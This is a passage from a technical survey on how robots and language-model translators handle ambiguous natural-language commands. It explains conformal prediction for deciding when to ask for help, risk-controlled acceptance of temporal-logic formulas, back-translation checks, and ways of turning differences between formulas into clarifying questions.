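where p(g) is the probability of goal g and Q(a, g) is the total cost of taking action a and then continuing as well as possible towards g. It could turn the fork and move towards all the bites at once. People finished faster, used the joystick less and preferred this method for eating, although they had no clear preference in a simpler grasping task. When the hand was exactly between two goals, no movement helped with both, so the robot had to wait for more evidence.

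Waiting is useful only if a message, an observation or an answer could arrive before the robot has to choose. It worked with the joystick because the robot kept receiving evidence from the user's input. If a speaker sends the robot off and goes back to work, the robot will reach the fork knowing no more about what they meant than when it left.

Current training may also discourage language-model assistants from acting this way. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that rewarding a model for highly rated single responses discourages it from hedging or asking questions. The paper instead proposes an assistant that stays uncertain about the user's goal, and tests it in a Minecraft-based game where the assistant helps build a structure without knowing the plan.

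### Too many formulas, or the wrong ones

The combined automaton can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. The errand's eighteen possible specifications have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets, and a planner that tested each one to find the best achievable subset might need that many searches. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* avoids these separate searches by building a single weighted automaton for all the formulas. Overlap between readings also keeps the automaton smaller, as in the table-setting task, where 25 formulas needed only 3,025 states. If the automaton is still too large, the planner can drop unlikely formulas, but it should first check that none of them describes a serious harm.

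A missing formula is harder to deal with. In the first example, visiting the pharmacy first satisfied a total weight of 1.0, but only because the list contained no reading with the bank first. If one speaker in ten needs cash before going to the pharmacy, the robot will fail that speaker despite having calculated that its plan was certain to be right. The calculation also leaves out any requirement missing from every candidate, such as the park ban.

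When the possible goals are hard to list, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose an assistant that tries to increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing the goal. A delivery robot could borrow part of this idea by avoiding steps that would be hard to undo under almost any reading, such as spending the speaker's money or handing over their only copy of a prescription. This preserves the speaker's options, but the robot still needs another way to decide where to go.

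## How does conformal prediction decide when to ask for help?

If no route suits every plausible reading of a command, the robot has to choose a reading or ask. A language model can attach a confidence to each candidate formula, such as its share of the samples, but the robot can't decide whether to act from a share of 60% alone. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a cut-off using commands whose correct formulas the designer already knows, then keeps every candidate formula that passes it. The robot acts if one formula is left and asks for help if there are several.

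### Finding the threshold

Suppose the designer has a calibration set of 200 commands with their correct formulas and wants the method to keep the correct formula for at least 95% of new commands.

1. For each calibration command, subtract the model's confidence in the correct formula from 1. The result, called the nonconformity score, is 0 if every sample was correct and 1 if none was.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where N is the number of commands, 1 − α is the target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Since 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, the threshold q is the 191st smallest score.
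3. For a new command, keep every formula whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

The formulas that remain are the prediction set. If q is 0.7, every formula that makes up at least 30% of the samples stays. Of the ten earlier samples for the errand, six had no required order, three put the pharmacy first and one was a translation error. The first two formulas stay and the error does not, so the robot asks about the order. If q had been 0.5, only the unordered formula would have stayed, and the robot would have set off without asking.

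The 95% comes from ranking the scores. If the new command comes from the same source as the 200 calibration commands, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The correct formula passes if that score is among the lowest 191, which has a probability of at least 191/201, or just over 95%. If no scores tie, the probability is also at most 95.5%, so a 95% target means missing the correct formula about one time in twenty.

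This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A model that is often confidently wrong produces high calibration scores, which raise q and make the prediction sets larger, so the system asks more questions. A high target also requires enough calibration examples. For a target of 99%, the designer needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula selects a position past the end of the list of scores and the method has to keep every possible answer.

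The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over commands. With 200 examples and a 95% target, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a designer who calibrates only once may want to set a slightly higher target.

### The first use in robot planning

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Its system, KnowNo, chooses the robot's next action rather than a formula. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each one serves as its confidence in that action. If several letters pass the threshold,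 a person picks one of them, supplies the missing action if E is right, or stops the robot.

Comparing the probabilities of the letters, rather than of whole sentences, avoids a bias towards short plans, because language models tend to give longer sentences lower probabilities.

In a task with several steps, each step depends on the ones before it, so the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one calibration example and score it by its worst step. If the model's confidence in the correct action was 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 over three steps, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. When the score is within the threshold, the correct action passes at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

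The researchers calibrated with 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They also calibrated to a level above the target, roughly 89% for a target of 85%, so that the guarantee would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% probability.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a limit. They tuned the limit so that both methods chose correct plans equally often in simulation, then ran both on real robots using Google's PaLM 2 model:

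| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average options kept | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

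KnowNo achieved the same planning success while asking for help 14 percentage points less often. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, where the prompt deliberately left out some of the user's preferences. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, which is why the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly.

KnowNo compensates for a weaker language model by asking for help more often. In a test with GPT-3.5, which favoured answer options labelled D and E whatever they stood for, KnowNo still chose correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the stronger model.

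### Does the robot ask about the right commands?

A robot can reach its target success rate and still ask poor questions. If someone asks for a soda and the prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the set counts as a success because it includes the drink the person wanted. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) therefore measured how often a robot asks about clear instructions and how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask. They tested KnowNo, using GPT-4 and a target of 85%, on 200 household instructions, many involving safety. They also tested their own method, which first retrieves worked examples that explain why certain actions suit similar instructions.

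| | KnowNo | Worked examples with conformal prediction | Worked examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the intended action | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asks when the instruction is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when it acts without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set contains exactly the valid actions | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it asked for help on half of the clear instructions and was wrong in a third of the cases it handled alone. The target limits errors over all instructions together, so the errors may be concentrated in the cases where the robot doesn't ask. The last column shows the results when the model listed the valid actions directly. This method did best on every measure of accuracy, but without calibration there is no guarantee that it would reach a chosen target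 elsewhere.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested ambiguity more directly in *AmbiK*, writing 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions in which one version is clear and the other is ambiguous. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, the clear version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the ambiguous version asks for coffee in a mug. They tried KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models from 2024 or earlier. The prediction sets were usually about the same size for both versions, so a robot using them would ask for help nearly always or hardly ever. The GPT models tended to give their first choice a far higher score than the rest, which left only one option in the set. In most cases, asking the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results than the conformal methods.

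Ivanova and colleagues also repeated KnowNo's kitchen test with its original instructions and GPT-3.5, and got results close to the published ones (79% success, asking 80% of the time). However, the test's short, uniform instructions may have been easier than real ones.

Other work tries to reduce the number of questions by changing the model. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model on 4,000 missions in a grid world, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. They added a penalty that applies when the correct action is in the prediction set and another action is too. If p is the model's confidence in the correct action, r its confidence in the strongest rival and δ = 1 − q the cut-off, the penalty is

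r − δ if p ≥ δ and r > δ, and 0 otherwise.

In practice, the method uses a smooth version of this function. With a 95% target, the penalty reduced the share of steps where the robot asked for help from 12.7% to 9.7% and raised the share of missions it finished without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. The success rate stayed at 98.7%.

This helps when the instruction is clear and the rival action is a mistake, but it could do harm when the instruction is ambiguous. If the training label for "the pharmacy and the bank" is always the unordered formula, the penalty trains the model to exclude "pharmacy first" from the prediction set, even though some speakers mean that order.

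### Building an LTL formula symbol by symbol

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to translation into LTL. The system gives a language model the command, a list of the robot's skills and the formula so far, and prompts it for the next symbol. For the errand, the model would start with an empty formula and might propose F, then p, then ∧, and so on until it produces an end mark. The formula F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k takes nine symbols plus the end mark.

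At each step the system queries GPT-4o ten times. It discards malformed answers and merges propositions that mean the same thing, such as picking up "the red box" and picking up "the red package". It then uses each symbol's share of the remaining answers as the confidence in that symbol. The method therefore works with commercial models that don't reveal their internal probabilities.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, reduces the number of questions to the user. If only one of GPT-4o's symbols passes the threshold, the system uses it. If several pass, the system asks DeepSeek-V3 the same question and keeps the symbols that pass for both models. If only one remains, the system uses it. If several remain, the user chooses. If the correct symbol is missing, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

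The score is the same worst-step score as in KnowNo, but it covers both models. Suppose that in a calibration command the correct symbol gets all ten answers from each model at every step except one, where the correct symbol, G, gets eight of GPT-4o's answers and six of DeepSeek-V3's. The lowest share is 0.6, so the command's score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Because the score uses the lower of the two shares, a score within the threshold means that the correct symbol has passed for both models at every step. Keeping only the symbols on which the models agree therefore doesn't discard it.

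The researchers wrote 1,000 delivery and transport commands with reference formulas. For each target, they drew 200 commands for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this ten times.

| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Steps needing the user | Commands needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
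| 95% | no | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | no | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | no | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

The success rates are all close to their targets, and the small differences mean little because each rate is based on about 200 test translations. The second model had a much larger effect, reducing the share of commands that needed a person from 36.5% to 4% at the 99% target. When the system always took GPT-4o's most frequent symbol and never asked for help, it got 87.4% of 182 commands right. The success rate in the first row of the table is about seven points higher, also without help from the user, so most of that improvement probably came from the second model.

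Sampling fewer answers also leads to more requests for help. With a 95% target and no second model, cutting the samples from ten to five per step raised the share of commands needing the user from 30% to 58%. The success rate hardly changed, because the method makes up for a coarser measure of confidence by asking more questions.

Most of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(m ∧ photo) ∧ G m, where m means being at the monument. This requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula is F(m ∧ photo ∧ G m), which lets the robot travel there first.

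Generating the formula symbol by symbol also leads to questions that are hard for users to answer. The unordered formula for the errand begins with "F", and the ordered one, (¬b U p) ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k, begins with "(". A user who cares about the order would have to know which of these two symbols leads to the ordered formula, and even experts misread whole LTL formulas.

For some of these questions, every option would be correct. The formulas F p ∧ F b and F b ∧ F p are equivalent, but they differ at the second symbol, so both p and b could pass the threshold. Sundarsingh and colleagues allow for this by having the user pick whichever correct symbol the model produced more often. A system that compared finished formulas for equivalence would not need to ask the user in these cases.

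### When the test commands or the user differ

The argument about ranks fails if new commands come from a different source. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the thresholds from the delivery commands and tested 200 commands about sending data, greeting people and exploring unknown areas:

| Target | Correct formulas | Commands needing the user |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 80.5% | 4% |
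| 99% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99% target, the error rate rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of commands that needed human help rose only from 4% to 6%. The small increase in requests for help gave little indication that the commands differed from the data used to develop the system. In most of the errors, the correct symbol was missing from the prediction set of one or both models.

Some changes do less harm. When Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros replaced the balls and keys in their grid world with traffic cones and cars but kept the same four types of mission, success stayed at 98.1%. A calibration set may therefore transfer better to new objects than to new kinds of task, though the two experiments used different systems.

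*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this brought coverage (how often the prediction set contains the correct answer) closer to the target. This weighting can't help much if no calibration example resembles the new command, for example if the designer has only delivery tasks to calibrate a robot that greets visitors.

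The guarantee also assumes that the user always picks the right answer from the set. If users chose wrongly on a tenth of the commands that need their help, accuracy at the 99% target would fall by 3.65 percentage points without a second model and by 0.4 with one. Asking users for help less often therefore helps preserve the guarantee and saves them time.

### When only one reading counts as correct

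One of the commands in the ConformalNL2LTL data set tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it gets to street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. Let r be region 5, s street 4, and D the formula for the delivery. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that the command supports two formulas:

(¬r U s) ∧ D

¬r U (s ∧ D)

The first lets the robot make the delivery at any time. The second requires the whole delivery to happen once the robot has reached street 4. If the robot delivers the pass, then reaches street 4, and never enters region 5, its trace satisfies only the first. The researchers chose the first as the reference because it matched what they had in mind, so the second counts as an error.

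They acknowledge that another user might mean the second formula, and that the guarantee holds only for commands interpreted as they are in the calibration set. Their extension to several correct formulas has the same limitation, because it accepts only formulas that are equivalent to one another.

A small example shows what follows for ambiguous commands. Suppose 40 of 200 calibration commands are ambiguous, and 30% of the people who give such a command mean its less common reading. The model produces the more common reading in all ten samples every time, and makes no other mistakes. There are two ways to label the calibration set:

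- The designer labels every ambiguous command with the more common reading. All 200 scores are 0, so q is 0 and every prediction set has one formula. The measured success rate is 100%, but 12 of the 200 speakers (6%) get the wrong errand and nobody asks them anything.
- Each speaker says what they meant. Now 12 scores are 1 and 188 are 0. With a 90% target, q is the 181st smallest score, which is 0. The robot never asks, and its true success rate of 94% meets the target. With a 95% target, q is the 191st smallest score, which is 1. Every possible formula passes, and the robot asks about every command, including the clear ones.

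No target makes this robot ask about only the 40 ambiguous commands, because a threshold can separate commands only if the model's confidence differs between them, and here it doesn't. The second way of labelling is still better, because the designer can at least see the 6%. KnowNo's guarantee was meant to work with this kind of labelling, in which users state their true intentions during calibration.

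Real models show the same tendency, though less extremely. In Richter and Papadakis's study, ten sampled programs agreed on about half of the ambiguous tasks. Measuring the model's internal probabilities, as KnowNo does, may not help either. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that such measures can give a high probability to a generic answer that fits several readings, so the model appears certain.

Even when the calibration labels are perfect, average coverage can hide frequent misses on ambiguous commands. Suppose 20% of commands are ambiguous and the prediction set always contains the right formula for the clear ones. The set can then miss the speaker's meaning in a quarter of the ambiguous commands and still reach 95% coverage overall, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. A designer who wants to know the coverage on ambiguous commands has to measure it separately.

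Majority votes create a similar gap. If seven of ten people think the errand allows either order and three think the pharmacy comes first, a vote keeps only the majority's label. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) showed on artificial data with overlapping categories that sets calibrated on voted labels contained the true label much less often than the target rate. Its remedy is to draw several labels for each example, in proportion to how likely each one is. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), this weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, here from 95% to 90%, and a different kind of score restores the full 95%.

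*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) requires the prediction set to contain every correct option, whereas KnowNo requires only one acceptable action. It scores each calibration example as one minus the model's confidence in the correct option it rated least likely. For "move the cup to a bin", with two bins, both are correct. If the model gives one bin 0.8 and the other 0.15, the score is 0.85. Labelling only the first bin as correct would have given 0.2. The higher scores lower the confidence cut-off until both bins pass and the robot asks for help.

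They also change how the model estimates its confidence. The model first lists what the user might want and how likely each intention is, then rates the options separately for each intention. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for the same change in question answering, because the spread of a model's answers can make a question look less or more ambiguous than it is.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. Their version met the target and asked fewer needless questions than versions that had the model state its confidence directly or reason step by step first. Asking raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with a similar system that didn't calibrate its confidence. When the only option left in the set was "none of the above", the robot asked a person to correct its movements instead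 of its understanding.

These tests had only 40 instructions per task, and the ambiguous ones usually had two possible answers. Including every correct answer in the prediction set is harder when there are more of them. Liang and colleagues tried a version of conformal prediction that allows several correct answers, and found that its sets were too large to be useful. The errand has up to eighteen possible specifications. Whoever labels the calibration set would have to decide which of these a competent speaker could mean, and the guarantee would not cover any they missed.

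## Can the rate of wrong formulas that reach execution be bounded?

A prediction set with several formulas is useful only if someone can choose among them, because a planner can execute just one. If nobody can, the system makes a simpler decision, whether to accept the translator's formula or decline the command. Wang and colleagues' SCP-NL2TL adds this decision to an existing translator and limits its joint risk, which is the share of all commands for which the system accepts a wrong formula. It uses only the command and the translator's output.

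### Scoring a formula

The system scores each formula from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the formula looks less reliable. Half of the score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English without access to the command. GPT-5.4 then rates how well this English matches the command, from 0 to 100, on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. An average rating of 90 gives a back-translation score of 0.1.

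For the errand, the faulty formula F p ∧ F b ∧ F ¬k might translate back into English as "be at the pharmacy at some point, at the bank at some point, and outside the park at some point". The last part is much weaker than "avoiding the park", and the judge could notice this even if the translator made the same mistake every time.

The other half of the score is the disagreement among five repeated translations of each command. On STL, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong when they all agreed. Back-translation can catch some of the mistakes that all five translations share.

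An ambiguous command can do well on both halves of the score. The formula F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k translates back into a fair paraphrase of the errand, and all five samples may agree on it. The score would then be close to zero even if the speaker needs to visit the bank first, which the formula does not require.

### From a score to a decision

The system accepts formulas that score at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold with a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed from conformal prediction. The designer scores the translator's formulas for a calibration set, marks the wrong ones, and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

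(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration commands and α is the risk budget. With 199 commands and a budget of 10%, the rule allows at most 19 accepted errors, since (19 + 1)/200 = 0.10. In effect, the software sorts the 199 formulas by score, accepts them from the lowest upwards, and stops before the 20th error.

If the new command comes from the same source as the 199 calibration commands, each of the 200 is equally likely to be the new one. The system can accept a wrong formula for the new command only if that formula is among the 20 wrong formulas with the lowest scores. Otherwise, a threshold high enough to accept it would also accept at least 20 calibration errors, which the rule does not allow. The probability of accepting a wrong formula for the new command is therefore at most 20/200, or 10%. Like the coverage guarantee, this bound is an average over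 calibration sets.

Formulas with equal scores pass or fail together, which can make a small budget impossible to meet. With five samples, disagreement has only five possible values. In a calibration set of 600 STL commands, 161 wrong formulas shared the lowest value, so disagreement alone could not meet any budget below 162/601, or 27%. Back-translation gives finer scores, and averaging the two scores lowered this limit to 4.8%. If the budget is below the limit, the system declines every command.

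### How many commands it accepted

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three formal languages: STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlapping". The STL and LTL commands came from *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) and contain placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of places and actions. GPT-5.2 translated these commands after seeing twenty examples, and a small LLaMA model trained for the task translated the SpaTiaL commands. The researchers divided each language into three difficulty levels. They drew 200 calibration commands and 150 test commands per level, and repeated this 100 times.

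| | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formulas before selection, by level | 42–55% | 50–65% | 4–31% |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
| AUROC of back-translation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| AUROC of their average | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |
| Commands accepted with a 10% budget | 34.7% | 0% | 88.9% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates wrong formulas from correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong formula scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

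The last row comes from calibrating all three levels of a language together. For LTL, too many wrong formulas had the lowest scores, so the system declined every command. When the researchers calibrated each level separately, the system accepted some LTL commands at two levels but none at the level with the shortest formulas, where GPT-5.2 was wrong 65% of the time.

GPT-5.2 got about 47% of the STL commands wrong, so a system that accepted commands at random could accept only 0.10/0.47, or 21%, before exceeding the budget. A score that perfectly separated right from wrong would let a system accept the 53% that were right and another 10% that were wrong, or 63% in all. The actual score allowed 34.7%, about a third of the way from 21% to 63%.

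With a 10% budget, the average joint risk stayed below the bound at all three STL levels, at 6.9%, 9.7% and 9.4%. The joint risk was between 32.6% and 37.3% when the researchers instead set the threshold with the quantile rule of ordinary conformal prediction, which controls how many formulas pass, whether or not they are right.

### Is back-translation a good test?

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested back-translation on 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements about programs and mathematics. The score was the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful statements and its accuracy on faulty ones. A judge that compared the requirement with an English back-translation of the formal statement scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than a model that compared the requirement with the formal statement directly, when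 both had the same list of things to look for. When the model writing the back-translation could see the requirement, the judge missed more faulty statements, presumably because the back-translation echoed the requirement. When judges also saw the formal statement, back-translation helped weaker judges a great deal but made almost no difference for the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Direct comparison can fail badly with weak judges. In *FOL-Proof*'s tests, one small model accepted 97.8% of correct logic translations but rejected only 4.8% of incorrect ones. Stricter checks that translated the formula into English and back rejected nearly everything. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) acknowledges that passing such a check does not prove a translation correct. A model could accurately translate the faulty errand formula into English and then back into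 the same faulty formula.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its back-translation check, which used three models, agreed with experts on 398 of 400 STL cases, while two models that directly compared the formula with the requirement agreed with experts on 92.8% and 94.4%. This result looks hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.634 that Wang and colleagues found for STL. One likely reason for the difference is that experts wrote and reviewed the requirements in Ye and Yin's test, whereas Wang and colleagues counted a formula as wrong whenever it differed from the benchmark's stored answer, even if it was a fair reading of the sentence.

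### What a 10% budget permits

Joint risk is the share of all commands that lead to a wrong formula being accepted, so the error rate among executed formulas can be much higher. Out of 1,000 STL commands, the system accepts 347, and a joint risk of 10% allows 100 of those to be wrong, which is an error rate of 29%. That is better than the 47% without any selection, but few people would trust a delivery robot that went on the wrong errand that often. A system can also achieve a joint risk of zero by declining every command.

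Bai and Jin (2026) explain in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* when each measure is appropriate. Joint risk suits someone with a fixed limit on total errors, such as an operator who can tolerate 100 misdirected trips per 1,000 requests. The error rate among accepted cases is better if the system should act only when the risk is low. It also matters more to a user who sees the robot set off and is deciding whether to call it back.

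The threshold rule above cannot simply target the error rate among accepted formulas, because it requires a loss that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. Joint risk meets this condition, since accepting fewer formulas can only remove errors. The error rate among accepted formulas, however, can rise. If the formula with the lowest score is wrong and the next nine are right, accepting all ten gives an error rate of 10%, while accepting only the first gives 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

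Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, provides a looser bound for the error rate among accepted cases:

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

Here K is the largest shift in the threshold's rank from removing a single example, and E[K] is its average. With α = 0.10, 199 calibration commands and E[K] = 5, the bound is 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.145. If the score ranks formulas poorly, K can be large and the bound may be useless.

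*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proposes calibrating in two stages. The first decides which cases to answer, and the second uses only the calibration examples that pass the first. This gives a guarantee for the answered cases but leaves less data for the second stage. At an acceptance rate of 34.7%, about 69 of 200 calibration commands would remain.

### Tightening the formula before declining

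A system can also reduce the risk by making the formula stricter. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) samples ten formulas, groups the equivalent ones, and joins the most common groups with "and". If the combined formula implies the one the speaker intended, a robot that satisfies the combined formula also satisfies the intended one, even if none of the samples was exactly right.

For the errand, suppose the samples include the unordered formula, the pharmacy-first formula and the faulty one with F ¬k. Joining all three with "and" gives the pharmacy-first formula with a full park ban. The faulty sample doesn't change the result, because a robot that is never in the park is outside it at some moment. But the combined formula is still wrong for a speaker who needs the robot to go to the bank first.

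Calibration chooses how many groups to join. Bayat and Jungers used 300 formulas and their English versions for calibration and another 826 for testing, all for a vehicle moving among coloured regions. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the translations. They counted a formula as wrong only if it did not imply the intended one:

| | Controllers issued | Joint risk | Error rate among issued controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
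| One sample, no calibration | 88.5% | 22.7% | 26% |
| Three groups joined, 15% budget | 84.6% | 13.5% | 16% |
| 10% budget | 0% | 0% | – |

The method cut the error rate considerably and declined only a few more commands. It could not meet the 10% budget, because joining formulas doesn't correct a mistake that all the samples share. Even with every group joined, the combined formula was satisfiable and implied the intended one for only 82.2% of the commands.

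### Commands unlike the calibration set

These bounds assume that new commands resemble the calibration set, so Wang and colleagues added a filter that runs before translation. It converts the command into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together, and measures the average distance D to the nearest commands in a reference set. It then compares D with the distances of m ordinary commands by calculating

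p = (1 + number of ordinary commands at least as far away) / (m + 1).

The system declines the command if p is below 0.05, so it declines a familiar command at most 5% of the time. With m = 50, p is below 0.05 only when at most one of the 50 ordinary commands is as far away. An earlier method, *SConU* (2025), detects unusual levels of uncertainty in a model's answers, so it can run only after the model has answered.

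To test the filter, the researchers calibrated the system on one STL difficulty level and gave it commands from another. Without the filter, the joint risk exceeded the 10% budget in four of the six combinations, ranging from 10.9% to 15.1%. The filter brought three of these back under 10% and left the fourth at 15.1%. It did little for commands with three propositions, which looked ordinary whether the calibration commands were simpler or more complex. With the simplest commands, the system declined 39.5% of them in one combination and 32.1% in the other for the same joint risk, so the extra refusals were of correct formulas.

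The levels differed only in the number of propositions. A change of subject, such as from deliveries to greeting visitors, might be easier to detect. But a command with familiar wording can still be ambiguous, and the filter would probably let "the pharmacy and the bank" through.

### When the same command has two correct formulas

The benchmark contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. Suppose an instruction appears once with φ₁ as its correct formula and once with φ₂. A translator that returns φ₁ both times is right once and wrong once. The instruction and the returned formula are identical in both cases, so a score based only on them cannot distinguish the right translation from the wrong one. A better judge or more samples would not help, because the instruction lacks the information that separates the two cases.

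Some of these conflicts may come from how Chen and colleagues built much of their data. They generated random formulas, had GPT-3 describe them in English, and had people correct the descriptions. Two different formulas can easily end up with the same description, especially when placeholders replace the places and actions that might have made the meaning clear. The same problem occurs when real speakers use the same words for different tasks.

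The bound still holds despite conflicts of this kind if the calibration labels record what each speaker meant, but the conflicts use up the error budget. Suppose that 12 of 199 calibration commands come from speakers who meant a less common reading, and that the translator's formulas for those 12 commands all have the lowest score. A 10% budget allows 19 errors, and these commands use 12 of them. A 5% budget allows only nine, so the system has to decline every command, including the clear ones.

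### What declining leaves undone

A refusal prevents a wrong errand, but the user still needs the errand done and doesn't know what was unclear or how to rephrase it. The system often has useful clues. One STL command in Wang and colleagues' examples says that if one thing happens then another must, and that "this scenario" must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The translator and the benchmark disagreed about what the time limit applied to:

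G[3,12](a → b)

G(a → G[3,12] b)

The translator wrote the first formula, which applies the time limit to the whole rule. The stored answer is the second, which applies the limit only to b each time a occurs. "This scenario" could arguably mean either. The judge gave the translator's formula 95 out of 100 for logical structure but only 40 for time limits. The system combined the ratings into a score of 0.318 and declined the command.

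Ye and Yin's results suggest how much such details help. They told a translator either exactly what was wrong with its formula or only that the formula was incorrect and to try again. Qwen2.5-7B reached 76% accuracy with the specific corrections and 50% with the generic message, while the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% and 89.9%. The corrections went to language models rather than people, but a user who hears only that the robot has declined has just as little information to work with.

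Rephrasing a command until the system accepts it also weakens the protection, because the 10% bound applies to each attempt, not to the whole series. Suppose each attempt has a 34.7% chance of being accepted, including a 10% chance of being accepted with a wrong formula, independently of earlier attempts. If the user keeps rephrasing until the robot sets off, the robot will execute a wrong formula 0.10/0.347, or 29%, of the time.

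## How can the difference between two formulas be turned into a question?

A refusal leaves the user to guess what was unclear, but a translator that holds two different formulas can ask about something specific. The equivalence check that separates the formulas also produces a distinguishing trace, and a language model can describe both formulas in words. Researchers have built questions out of such differences in four ways:

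| What the user gets | Example for the errand |
|---|---|
| Parts of the formula | "the pharmacy and the bank" became F p ∧ F b. Is that correct? |
| A behaviour | The robot goes to the bank, then the pharmacy, then the bank again. Is that all right? |
| A question in words | Must the robot visit the pharmacy before the bank, or is either order fine? |
| A question alongside a demonstration | You went to the pharmacy and then the bank. Do these stops have to happen in that order? |

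### Showing parts of the formula

nl2spec, a tool by Cosler and colleagues, lists phrases from the sentence next to the pieces of formula the model derived from them. The user can correct, add or delete a piece, and the model then rewrites the whole formula with the new list in its prompt. The tool also samples several translations and offers alternative versions of a piece in a drop-down menu. For "b must hold in the next two steps", changing X X b to b ∨ X b was enough to produce the intended meaning.

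OpenAI's Codex, a 2022 model, translated 16 of the 36 hard sentences correctly on the first attempt. Editing the pieces fixed 15 more within three rounds, and the other five formulas had to be written by hand. The researchers did the editing themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who can't read b ∨ X b could have made the same corrections.

In nl2spec, the language model combines the translated pieces, so correct pieces can still produce a wrong formula. SynthTL, presented in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024), avoids this by arranging the pieces in a tree. Each parent shows how its children combine, and ordinary code assembles the formula. The user checks every small translation and every split but never has to read the whole formula. If all the options for a piece are wrong, the user supplies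 one.

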